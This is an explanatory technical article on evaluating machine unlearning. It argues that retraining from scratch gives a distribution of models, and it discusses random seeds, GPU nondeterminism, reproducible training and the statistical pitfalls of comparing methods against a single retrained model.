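# Judging machine unlearning against many retrained models instead of one

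## What retraining from scratch provides, and why it is a distribution

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for example when they withdraw their consent and no other lawful basis for processing remains. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists this right among the most frequently exercised data protection rights. Developers may also want to remove examples that are mislabeled or that an attacker has planted.

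*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email in which the UK Biobank tells researchers that some participants have withdrawn and no longer want their data used. The Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, and by then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on its data. Deleting a record from the database may keep it out of future models, but, as *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points out, its influence on existing models remains.

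The forget set, S, contains the examples to remove from the training data D. The remaining examples form the retain set, D∖S. The original model is trained on all of D, while a retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning method, U, modifies the original model to produce the unlearned model, for example by training it a little longer on the retain set or by deliberately raising its error on the forget set.

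### Why retraining is the standard

A model that never saw the forget set cannot have learned from it, provided that no other part of the training recipe depended on those examples. Retraining is always possible, because any learning algorithm can run on a smaller dataset, but large models can take weeks to train, and deletion requests keep arriving. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove the influence of some users' photographs from a model that predicts age from faces. The organisers allowed each method roughly 20% of the time that retraining would take.

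Some developers reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and retraining only the models that a request affects. This saves no computation if the forget set includes data from every part. Most other methods are approximate, and few of them come with a proof for neural networks. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, note that most proofs require a convex loss (one where every local minimum is a global minimum), which neural networks lack. Without a proof, developers have to test a method by running it, retraining without the forget set, and comparing the results.

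A retrained model may still classify many forget examples correctly, because it learned from similar examples in the retain set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress that the aim is to remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) deleted half the images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their original models misclassified none of the forget images, and their retrained models misclassified 9.47% on average. A method that raises the error on the forget set reached 61.37%. Judged against retraining, that method overshot badly, even though such a high error might look like thorough forgetting.

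The standard also applies only to listed examples, so it does not fit a request to remove a whole concept or a dangerous skill. Triantafillou and colleagues would call removing listed examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing concepts or skills. Matching retraining also does not guarantee privacy. In an example from *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the "model" is the sum of everyone's numbers. Perfect deletion subtracts one person's number, so anyone who saw the sum before and after can work out what that number was. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces the problem to the definition, which constrains the outputs but not what they reveal.

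### One recipe, many models

The initial weights and the order of the training examples are random, so training a neural network can be written as a randomised algorithm A. Running A on the retain set D∖S gives a random variable, A(D∖S). Each retrained model is one draw from the retraining distribution, which consists of all the models the training procedure can produce and their probabilities.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images differed by 1.4 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Results on individual images varied far more. For example, only 36.2% of the runs classified one particular test image correctly. The training recipe therefore determines only the probability that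 a model will classify that image correctly.

In 2019, Ginart and colleagues defined deletion so that the output of the deletion procedure must have the same distribution as the output of retraining. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) describes the goal of exact unlearning as computing a sample from the retraining distribution, starting from the original model.

### The two inequalities

Approximate unlearning relaxes equality to closeness, with a measure borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what an output reveals about any one person's data. A method U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models, both of these hold:

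Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

The set R can stand for any property of a model. For example, if 36% of retrained models classify this forget photograph correctly, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second inequality caps the share of unlearned models that do so at about 41%, and the first keeps it above about 32%. A large ε makes the guarantee worthless. At ε = 50, the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so an outcome could be nearly certain after unlearning and practically impossible after retraining. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited methods that have no formal guarantee, their lower bounds on ε frequently exceeded 50 to 60.

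When ε = δ = 0, the two probabilities are equal for every R, so the two distributions are identical. This is exact unlearning. An unlearned model and a retrained model can still differ, just as two fair dice have identical distributions but show different numbers five times in six. For example, 36.2% of runs classify Jordan's image correctly, so two independent runs of the same recipe will differ on whether they get it right about 46% of the time (2 × 0.362 × 0.638). A perfect unlearning method would disagree with a retrained model just as often. Hsu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that at ε = δ = 0 the unlearned and retrained models "are identical and cannot disagree", which would hold if training had a single possible outcome.

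Closeness between two individual models can mislead too. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that batches containing a deleted example can often be replaced with other batches that produce almost the same update. The same weights can then come from a dataset with the example or from one without it, so a developer could claim to have unlearned the example without changing the model. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms. The two inequalities meet this condition because they relate the procedure U to the procedure A, rather than one individual model to another.

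Some versions of the definition require the inequalities to hold for every dataset and every forget set. The competition organisers fixed both, which is a weaker requirement but one that an experiment can address. Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume an observer who knows the initial weights and the order of the data. The distributions must then be close for each choice of weights and order, and the models vary only through the remaining randomness, such as noise added to the updates. Without any remaining randomness, each distribution would be a single model, and if the two models differed at all, no finite ε would satisfy the inequalities with δ = 0.

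Their definition also allows a reference algorithm other than ordinary training, so it is worth checking which reference is used. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) notes that under its own version of the definition, an unlearner that ignores its inputs and always draws from the same distribution would pass, however useless its models. The paper therefore also requires an unlearner with nothing to delete to return a model close to the one it received.

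### Three kinds of seed

Randomness enters an evaluation in three places. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, distinguish the training seed, which fixes the randomness in training the original model, from the unlearning seed, which fixes the randomness in running the unlearning method. The retraining seed fixes the randomness in training a retrained model.

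Suppose a developer trains two original models, runs an unlearning method twice on each, and retrains three models from scratch.

| Model | Training seed | Unlearning seed | Retraining seed | Accuracy on forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 1 | 11 | – | 84% |
| Unlearned | 1 | 12 | – | 85% |
| Unlearned | 2 | 21 | – | 90% |
| Unlearned | 2 | 22 | – | 91% |
| Retrained | – | – | 31 | 86% |
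| Retrained | – | – | 32 | 88% |
| Retrained | – | – | 33 | 87% |

Changing the unlearning seed moves the result by one point, while changing the training seed moves it by six. With only training seed 1, the developer would report that the method falls below retraining, and with only training seed 2, the opposite. More unlearning seeds would not have revealed this, because those runs all start from the same original model. Some methods involve no randomness, so every unlearning seed gives the same unlearned model.

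### What to compare: weights, outputs or averages

The inequalities apply to distributions over whole models, which in practice have millions of weights or more. Nobody can estimate these distributions directly at scale, so researchers use proxies, as Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) note in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) allows for this by letting the distance between models be measured in either parameters or behaviour.

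The usual metric for comparing two models' weights is weight distance, which measures how far apart their parameters are. It is simple to compute but hard to interpret, because networks with very different weights can behave alike.

A second option is to compare the models' outputs on one example. The competition organisers fed each forget photograph to many unlearned and many retrained models, recorded one number per model based on the probability it gave to the correct answer, and compared the two sets of numbers. Output divergence, often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such distributions are. Hsu and colleagues explain that if two distributions of models satisfy the inequalities, so do the distributions of anything computed from those models. A clear difference in outputs is therefore evidence against a method. Similar outputs on the tested examples don't rule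 out a difference elsewhere, because the distributions of outputs can satisfy the inequalities even when the distributions of models do not.

Measures that average over a set of examples take the least computation and are the most common. The accuracy gap is the absolute difference in accuracy between an unlearned and a retrained model on a given set. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, subtract the gap on each of the forget, retain and test sets from one and multiply the results, so a score of 1 means the accuracies match on all three. A membership inference attack predicts whether an example was in the training data and then unlearned, or was never there, and evaluators usually report its success rate over many examples.

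An unlearning method can match the average accuracy of retrained models without matching their accuracy on individual images. Jordan reports a second image that 60.7% of runs classify correctly, so the average accuracy over it and the earlier 36.2% image is about 48%. A method that always got the earlier image wrong and got the second right 97% of the time would have about the same average.

### Test-sampling noise and run-to-run noise

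Any accuracy figure is subject to two easily confused kinds of noise. Sampling noise comes from testing on a finite sample of a larger population, so the same model would score slightly differently on another 10,000 images. Run-to-run noise comes from training, because another run produces a different model, which scores differently on the same images.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that repeated runs on the same questions cannot reveal sampling noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose one language model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and both always give the same answers. Repeating the test would show no variation, but the standard deviation from the choice of questions is about 5, so the lead of 2 is little evidence that the second model is better.

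Jordan's experiment quantifies both. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and for a single model with that accuracy the textbook formula gives a sampling noise of about 0.23 points on 10,000 images. The run-to-run standard deviation in accuracy was 0.149 points on the fixed test set. Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.033 points on the whole population from which the test images came. The runs made nearly independent errors, so each happened to get some borderline images right and others wrong, and these differences average out over enough images. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test set were just 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

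In some cases, though, the runs really do differ in quality. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older language model, 1,000 times on a small task, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 points for the whole population.

The 0.033 figure is not reassuring about unlearning, because the forget set is the exact list of examples whose influence has to be removed, not a sample that represents something larger. Wang notes that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs only the noise from repeated predictions, in which Wang includes the choice of training seed. The run-to-run noise on the forget examples therefore counts in full when measuring accuracy on them. This noise also grows as the set shrinks. If errors stay independent, accuracy on a forget set of 500 images like Jordan's test images would have a run-to-run standard deviation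 of roughly 0.67 points, over four times the figure for 10,000 images.

Sampling noise also matters for test-set accuracy, because the evaluator wants to know how the model will do on new data. Comparing the two models' results example by example cancels part of this noise. For a coding test with 164 problems, Wang puts the typical standard error of the difference between two models at 4 points with this pairing and 6 points without it. Retraining more models won't reduce the remaining sampling noise, but adding test examples will.

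## Where differences between retrained models come from, and whether they can be fixed

Run-to-run noise comes from random choices the training program makes. The program sets the network's initial weights at random. It shuffles the examples and splits them into batches, usually reshuffling before each epoch (a full pass over the data). Many programs also augment the data, for example by randomly flipping or cropping each image. Many use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not rely on any one part.

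For language models, the shuffle can also determine what the training sequences contain. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues used software that shuffles documents first and then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words). Changing the seed therefore changes which documents are joined together, as well as the order of training.

A developer can set a seed for each of these choices and repeat them exactly. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) points out that GPUs, the chips that do most training, also do not always add numbers in the same order, and this variation has no seed. A developer can switch it off, which makes training somewhat slower, but cannot choose a particular instance of it to repeat.

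### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result depends on the order:

(0.1 − 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.20000000298

(0.1 + 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.20000001788

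On the first line, the first two numbers cancel exactly, which leaves the 32-bit number closest to 0.2. On the second, 0.1 + 0.2 falls between two numbers the format can store, so the computer rounds it up, and the error remains after the subtraction.

Each output of a network layer is a sum of many products. To save time, a GPU splits this sum into segments, adds up the segments in parallel, and combines the partial sums. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a classic method in which the GPU adds each segment's result to the total as soon as it is ready. The order of these additions then depends on the order in which the segments finish, which can change from run to run.

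Adding the same numbers in a different order changes any one sum only by a tiny amount. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, shuffled lists of a million random 64-bit numbers and added them up again. They report that the total changed by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also ran one parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different answers, which differed only in the last two digits. When they forced the program to add in a fixed order, all ten answers matched.

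Moving to another type of GPU can change the order of operations even if every run on the first GPU is identical. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPUs differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the same matrix multiplication differently on each. Memory delays also differ, which affects the order in which threads finish. Even keeping the order the same may not produce identical results. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that a single high-level operation can turn into different machine instructions on different hardware, and that each version rounds a little differently.

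### How a tiny difference becomes a different model

These rounding errors matter because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed. They then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by a single bit, the smallest change a 32-bit number allows (about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in their example). The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Both models ended up at about 90% accuracy, but they were still different models.

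To compare this with the usual sources of randomness, they trained 100 models for each source, varying only that source. They also trained 100 models that differed only by one bit in one randomly chosen weight.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
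| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

With all four sources varying together, the standard deviation was 0.26 points. It would have been about 0.47 if each source had added its own share of noise, because the variances would have summed. Any one source is enough to change the course of training, and the others then add little. So a developer who fixes the initial weights but lets the data order vary removes almost none of the noise.

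This classifier did not use dropout, but a small language model in the same study did. Varying dropout and another random operation together gave a standard deviation of 0.19 in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Varying the initial weights gave 0.20.

The instability comes from having more than one layer. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, which has a convex loss, no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought the variation back. The variation also doesn't all arise at the start of training. Models that trained identically for the first 50 of their 500 epochs, and only then began to vary, ended up differing from each other nearly as much as models that varied from the start.

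The one-bit result held to varying degrees for several other networks. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, one-bit changes made two runs disagree on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when everything varied. Jordan replicated the experiment in 2023 and found the result depends on how long training lasts.

An older experiment seems to give GPU arithmetic a larger role. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained a 50-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 fifty times with the same seeds and fifty times with different ones, on hardware and software that are now dated. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with varied ones. Morin and Willetts conclude that GPU arithmetic accounts for nearly 74% of the standard deviation and outweighs the other sources.

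However, 74% is a ratio of standard deviations, and only variances add up, so GPU variation's share of the variance is 0.74², or about 55%. With fifty runs per group, the data are consistent with a share anywhere from about a third to nearly all. The later table also suggests that splitting the variance into shares means little, because switching off the GPU variation would leave more than 45% of it. Morin and Willetts do not state their units. If their figures are fractions, the spread is about ten times what Summers and Dinneen found on the same images, so the ratio is more informative than the figures themselves.

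### Evidence from language models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates two of the sources for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation in loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure rests on five runs, which is too few to make the small differences between them meaningful, but the pattern matches the one for images.

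With larger models, the spread depends heavily on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag, a common benchmark, was relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, but on a test of grammar alone, their scores differed by up to 1.6 points. *ReScraper* (2026) gives a standard deviation of about 0.004 across five seeds of a 400-million-parameter model, or 2.5% of the combined score of 0.154. Even that much variation could hide a small difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one.

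Training runs occasionally go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except for two of the ten models with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training, and they finished more than two standard deviations from the mean. An evaluator who had trained only one of those two models would have had an unusual reference and couldn't have known it was unusual.

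### Stable averages, unstable predictions

Jordan found that some of this variation in accuracy comes from which borderline test images a run happens to get right, not from a real difference in quality. For classifiers with two classes, Jordan also shows that the variance in accuracy between runs is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. This relies on calibration, meaning that among the images that 30–40% of runs label as cats, for example, about 30–40% are cats. A retrained model has never seen the forget set, so a forget set chosen at random serves as more test data. With an error rate of 5% and 1,000 forget examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

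The forecast is less reliable when training is short or the test data differ from the training data. Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.52 points for the whole population of images after 4 epochs of training, compared with 0.033 after 64. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimate was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on a set of sketches. A forget set unlike the retain set, such as all the records from one hospital, could likewise produce real differences between retrained models.

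Fine-tuning can also produce real differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and testing it on the same 1,000 questions. The choice of questions gives a margin of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. If errors were independent across questions, the variation between runs would be no larger than that margin, so some runs must have been better than others across many questions at once.

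Individual predictions vary between runs even when average accuracy is stable. In the experiment by Summers and Dinneen, accuracy varied by about a quarter of a percentage point, yet two runs disagreed on more than 10% of the test images, about as many as each run misclassified. Across 20 runs on ImageNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.10 percentage points, but two runs disagreed on 20.7% of images.

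Language models show the same contrast. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual multiple-choice answers and found a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5 by the end of training, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next token. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models later moved closer together again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was weakest on rare tokens and on content words, as opposed to words like "the" and "of". Names and personal details often consist of rare tokens, so retrained models may disagree most on the text that people ask developers to delete.

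### Making a training run repeatable

If randomness causes the differences between retrained models, one fix is to remove it, which is fairly easy on a single machine. Most machine-learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, which replaces operations whose order can vary with slower, fixed-order ones. Summers and Dinneen reported that this reduced speed by about 15% with the GPU library they used in 2021. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports a reduction of 20–30% for the global setting in PyTorch, a popular framework, and about 1% when only the one operation that caused differences in its network was rewritten. The paper confirms that repeated runs match by comparing hashes, short codes that change if any weight changes.

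Deterministic mode does not make training reproducible across different types of hardware. Srivastava and colleagues trained with the same software, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU and still got different models. They wanted to let an auditor repeat a company's training run on other hardware to check that the company had trained the model as promised.

Srivastava and colleagues solved the problem by controlling the rounding. The company and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each intermediate step, which removes most of the tiny differences. Occasionally, a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The company therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies those decisions. This method exactly reproduced the training of an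 image classifier with 23 million parameters and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on all three types of GPU.

Other developers make every machine calculate in the same way. *Verde* (2025) introduces a library that rewrites common operations so that they add numbers in the same order on any supported hardware. *OPEN-1B* comes with a tool that anyone can use to check any step of the model's pretraining on several types of GPU or on a CPU. *CertiSum* (2026) uses 4-bit numbers, whose products often add up exactly in 32-bit arithmetic. An exact sum needs no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Where exactness is not guaranteed, the system uses special exact operations. It produces identical models on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and also when developers split the work between GPUs differently. It is often still faster than ordinary 16-bit training.

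Repeatable training is also possible for large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as having a training system that is deterministic from end to end. But results can vary even after training is finished. The paper cites a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy moved by up to nine points when the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation changed, although its weights stayed the same. Evaluators should therefore test unlearned and retrained models on the same hardware with the same settings, or some of the difference between them may come from the test.

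### Why a repeatable run is still one draw

If a developer fixes every source of variation and retrains with seed 42, anyone can reproduce that model bit for bit. But seed 43 would have been an equally valid choice and would have given a different model. On the image that 36.2% of Jordan's runs classified correctly, a hundred reproductions of the seed 42 model would all give the same answer, so they wouldn't reveal how often retrained models get it right.

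Fixing the random seed makes a retrained model easier to check, but no more representative of the models that retraining could produce. Even a perfect unlearning method would almost never produce the exact model that a particular seed, such as 42, gives.

A single reference is correct when the training algorithm has no randomness. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) studies an algorithm that always produces the same model from the same data, so the retraining distribution is a single point, and exact unlearning means producing that model. A developer could also reduce an ordinary neural network's retraining distribution to a point by fixing the random seed, say at 42, in the training recipe. The definition would allow this, but the choice of seed would be arbitrary, and approximate methods would have practically no chance of producing the resulting model.

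### Why deleting data changes the run

Deleting examples changes the batches, so the original and retrained models differ in more than the forget set even when they use the same seed. Suppose a program trains on eight examples in batches of two, and its seed gives the order 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4. The developer then has to delete example 8.

| What the developer does | Batches |
|---|---|
| Original run | (5, 2) (8, 1) (7, 3) (6, 4) |
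| Closes the gap | (5, 2) (1, 7) (3, 6) (4) |
| Shuffles the seven remaining examples with the same seed | For example, (3, 6) (1, 5) (7, 2) (4) |
| Leaves the gap empty | (5, 2) (1) (7, 3) (6, 4) |
| Fills the gap with a retained example | (5, 2) (3, 1) (7, 3) (6, 4) |

All four alternatives train only on retained examples and use "the same seed", but they give different models because even a one-bit difference is enough to change the outcome. Closing the gap left by the removed examples changes every later batch. If the program draws its random crops or dropout choices from a single stream of random numbers, closing the gap may also change which crop each later image receives. With packed text, removing one document can shift all the text after it into different sequences. An evaluator who reports retraining "with the same seed" therefore needs to say how the program treats the gap.

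*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) makes this part of the definition. Its system logs which examples went into each batch during the original training. When a deletion request arrives, the system replays the log without the deleted examples and keeps the rest of the sequence unchanged. The paper distinguishes this replay from retraining on data that the developer has repacked. On single GPUs with the software and settings held fixed, replay gave bit-exact results for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

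The replay can start from a checkpoint saved before the first deleted example appeared, so it saves a lot of computation only if all the deleted examples came late in training. If 99 deleted examples are scattered randomly through a single pass over the data, the first appears on average 1% of the way through, so the system would have to repeat about 99% of the training.

Replay is a form of exact unlearning, so showing that the forget set is gone doesn't require comparing the replayed model with other retrained models. But as a reference for judging an approximate method, a replayed model has the same limitation as any other retrained model, because replay would have produced a different model if the original run had used a different seed.

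### Coupled runs

Researchers can also use shared randomness to measure how far a deletion moves a model. In a pair of coupled runs, one model trains on all the data and the other on the retain set, and the two share as much randomness as possible. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) used ten such pairs to calibrate a method with a formal guarantee. Both runs in a pair had the same initial weights, seeds, data order and hyperparameters. In the retain-set run, retained examples took the places of the deleted ones, as in the last row of the table, so the batches stayed aligned.

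Their method adds random noise to the weights to hide any difference between starting from the original model and starting from a retrained one. The further apart those two models may be, the more noise it needs, and too much noise ruins accuracy. The standard analysis limits every model's weights to a fixed distance C₀ from zero, so it has to allow for two models that are 2C₀ apart. Dolgova and Stich replace this worst case with Δ(ρ), the smallest distance that satisfies

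Pr[‖x − x′‖ ≤ Δ(ρ)] ≥ 1 − ρ

Let x be the original model's weights, x′ the retrained model's weights, and ρ the accepted probability that the two are further apart than Δ(ρ). Δ(ρ) can be much smaller than 2C₀ when it is measured on coupled pairs.

This way of pairing runs fits the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares two distributions without specifying which original model is paired with which retrained model. The analyst can therefore choose pairs that keep the models close together, as long as the original models and the retrained models each still follow the right distribution. Dolgova and Stich note that different couplings may give different values of Δ(ρ), so they fix the coupling as part of the certifying procedure.

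There are two reasons for caution. Filling the gaps makes some retained examples appear more often than others, so the second model in each pair is trained slightly differently from an ordinary retrained model. Ten pairs are also few for estimating a rare event. If ρ is 0.1, the largest of ten distances has only about a 65% chance of covering 90% of all pairs. Dolgova and Stich treat Δ(ρ) as a condition of their guarantee and show how to recalculate the guarantee for a finished run if later evidence suggests a larger value.

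Coupling is less useful for comparing what models do. Summers and Dinneen found that models whose training setups differed by only one bit disagreed as often as models that shared only the training recipe. Replacing examples is a much larger change than flipping a bit, so after long training from scratch, a coupled pair will probably disagree on about as many individual examples as two unrelated runs. An evaluator cannot attribute those disagreements to the deletion. Coupling may help more after brief fine-tuning, when small differences have had less time to grow.

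### Choosing which randomness belongs to the reference

An evaluator has to decide which sources of randomness the retraining distribution should include, and the choice can be easy to miss. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) proposes an unlearning method and tests it with three seeds, which change the initial weights but leave the data order and augmentation fixed. When training starts from scratch, each seed gives a new original model and a new retrained model. When it starts from a pretrained checkpoint, the initial weights are fixed too, so all three seeds share one retrained model.

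This affects how to read their error bars. On Zhao and colleagues' combined accuracy score, SalUn, an earlier unlearning method, reached 0.926 ± 0.036 when training started from scratch and 0.959 ± 0.003 when it started from the checkpoint. The two error bars are not comparable, because the first includes variation in the retrained model and the second does not, so the smaller one doesn't show that the second result is more certain. With the checkpoint, the best version of the new method scored 0.972 ± 0.015, a lead of 0.013 over SalUn. Tang and colleagues measured that lead against a single retrained model, and a different data order would have produced a different retrained model.

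Changing the data order for each retrained model could have fixed this. A particular order is rarely part of the training recipe, because the developer would have accepted any other. If the forget set played no part in pretraining, the shared checkpoint is part of the recipe, and every retrained model should start from it.

The simplest policy is to fix what the recipe specifies and vary everything else, using a new seed for every source of randomness in each run. This takes no extra compute, since each retrained model needs a full run anyway, and the evaluator does not have to guess which source matters most. The same policy should apply to the original models. If they differ only in their initial weights while the retrained models differ in every source of randomness, a gap between the two groups may partly reflect that mismatch. Varying the original models is especially important because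 Lanyon and colleagues found that unlearning results typically vary more across training seeds than retrained models do.

A narrower reference makes sense if the question is narrower. An auditor checking whether a company carried out a particular retraining run needs that exact run, with its seed, hardware and rounding. Someone testing a guarantee against an observer who knows the initial weights and data order has to hold them fixed on both sides of the comparison. For judging an unlearning method in general, deterministic mode is still worth using where practical. The evaluator can train many models with different seeds and record each seed and the hardware so that others can reproduce any of the models exactly.

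## How a single retrained model misjudges a method in either direction

The simplest evaluation retrains one model as the reference and scores each unlearning method by the gap in accuracy between its model and the reference. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) considers random factors a more critical problem for this approach than the computation it requires.

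Suppose a forget set has 1,000 examples, and retrained models classify 95% of them correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between runs. Jordan's formula predicts this standard deviation for a two-class problem with a 5% error rate. Suppose also that the accuracies are normally distributed.

### The gap between two correct models

Consider a method that reproduces the retraining distribution exactly. Its accuracy U and the reference's accuracy R are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Because variances add, the difference U − R has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2·σ. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected accuracy gap is

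E|U − R| = √2·σ · √(2/π) = 2σ/√π

With σ = 0.5, the average gap is about 0.56 points. The gap would exceed one point in about 16% of comparisons, and the two models would get the same number of examples right in only about 6%. Averaging the gaps over repeated comparisons would not bring the result to zero, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel once their signs are removed.

The accuracy gap can even favour a worse method. A method that always produced a model with exactly the average retrained accuracy would have an expected gap of 0.40 points. If its models were always 0.3 points above that average, the expected gap would be 0.47, still less than the 0.56 for a perfect method. Neither method reproduces the spread of retrained models, but both stay near the middle of the distribution. Their expected gaps are smaller because a random retrained model is closer, on average, to the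 middle than to another random retrained model.

*AI Engram* (2026) allows for this by comparing models retrained with different seeds. These models score below 1 on both Zhao and colleagues' combined accuracy measure and the similarity of their internal representations. The paper treats these values as a realistic upper bound for unlearning methods. They are better described as the average scores of a perfect method, since a method with too little variation can score higher.

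### False failures, false passes and wrong rankings

Some of the 0.56 points comes from the unlearned model's randomness. Holding that model fixed and repeatedly drawing a new reference would isolate the reference's effect. The evaluator passes any method with a gap of at most 0.5 points.

An unlearned model whose accuracy equals the retraining mean fails whenever the reference lands more than one standard deviation from that mean, which happens in about 32% of draws. A model that is 1.0 point too accurate passes whenever the reference lands between 0.5 and 1.5 points above the mean, which happens in about 16% of draws. Raising the threshold to 1.0 point would cut the false failures to about 5%, but the model that is 1.0 point too accurate would then pass half the time.

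Rankings can be even less reliable. Suppose method A is 0.3 points above the retraining mean and method B is 0.5 points below it, so A is closer. B will appear closer whenever the reference falls below the midpoint between them, which is 0.1 points below the mean. That is a fifth of a standard deviation, so the evaluator ranks the two methods wrongly in about 42% of draws.

Ranking can be just as unreliable when the errors are larger. If A were 3.0 points too high and B 3.2 points too low, the midpoint between them would be the same, so the ranking would still be wrong in 42% of draws. The ranking is much more reliable when both methods err in the same direction. If one is 0.3 points too high and the other 0.5, the ranking is wrong in about 21% of draws, and if both are more than 1.5 points too high, it is almost never wrong.

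### An error that every method shares

A results table usually compares every method with the same retrained model. If that model's accuracy happens to be half a point low or high, every comparison shifts with it:

| Method's offset from the retraining mean | Gap if the reference is at the mean | Gap if the reference is 0.5 low | Gap if the reference is 0.5 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
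| +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

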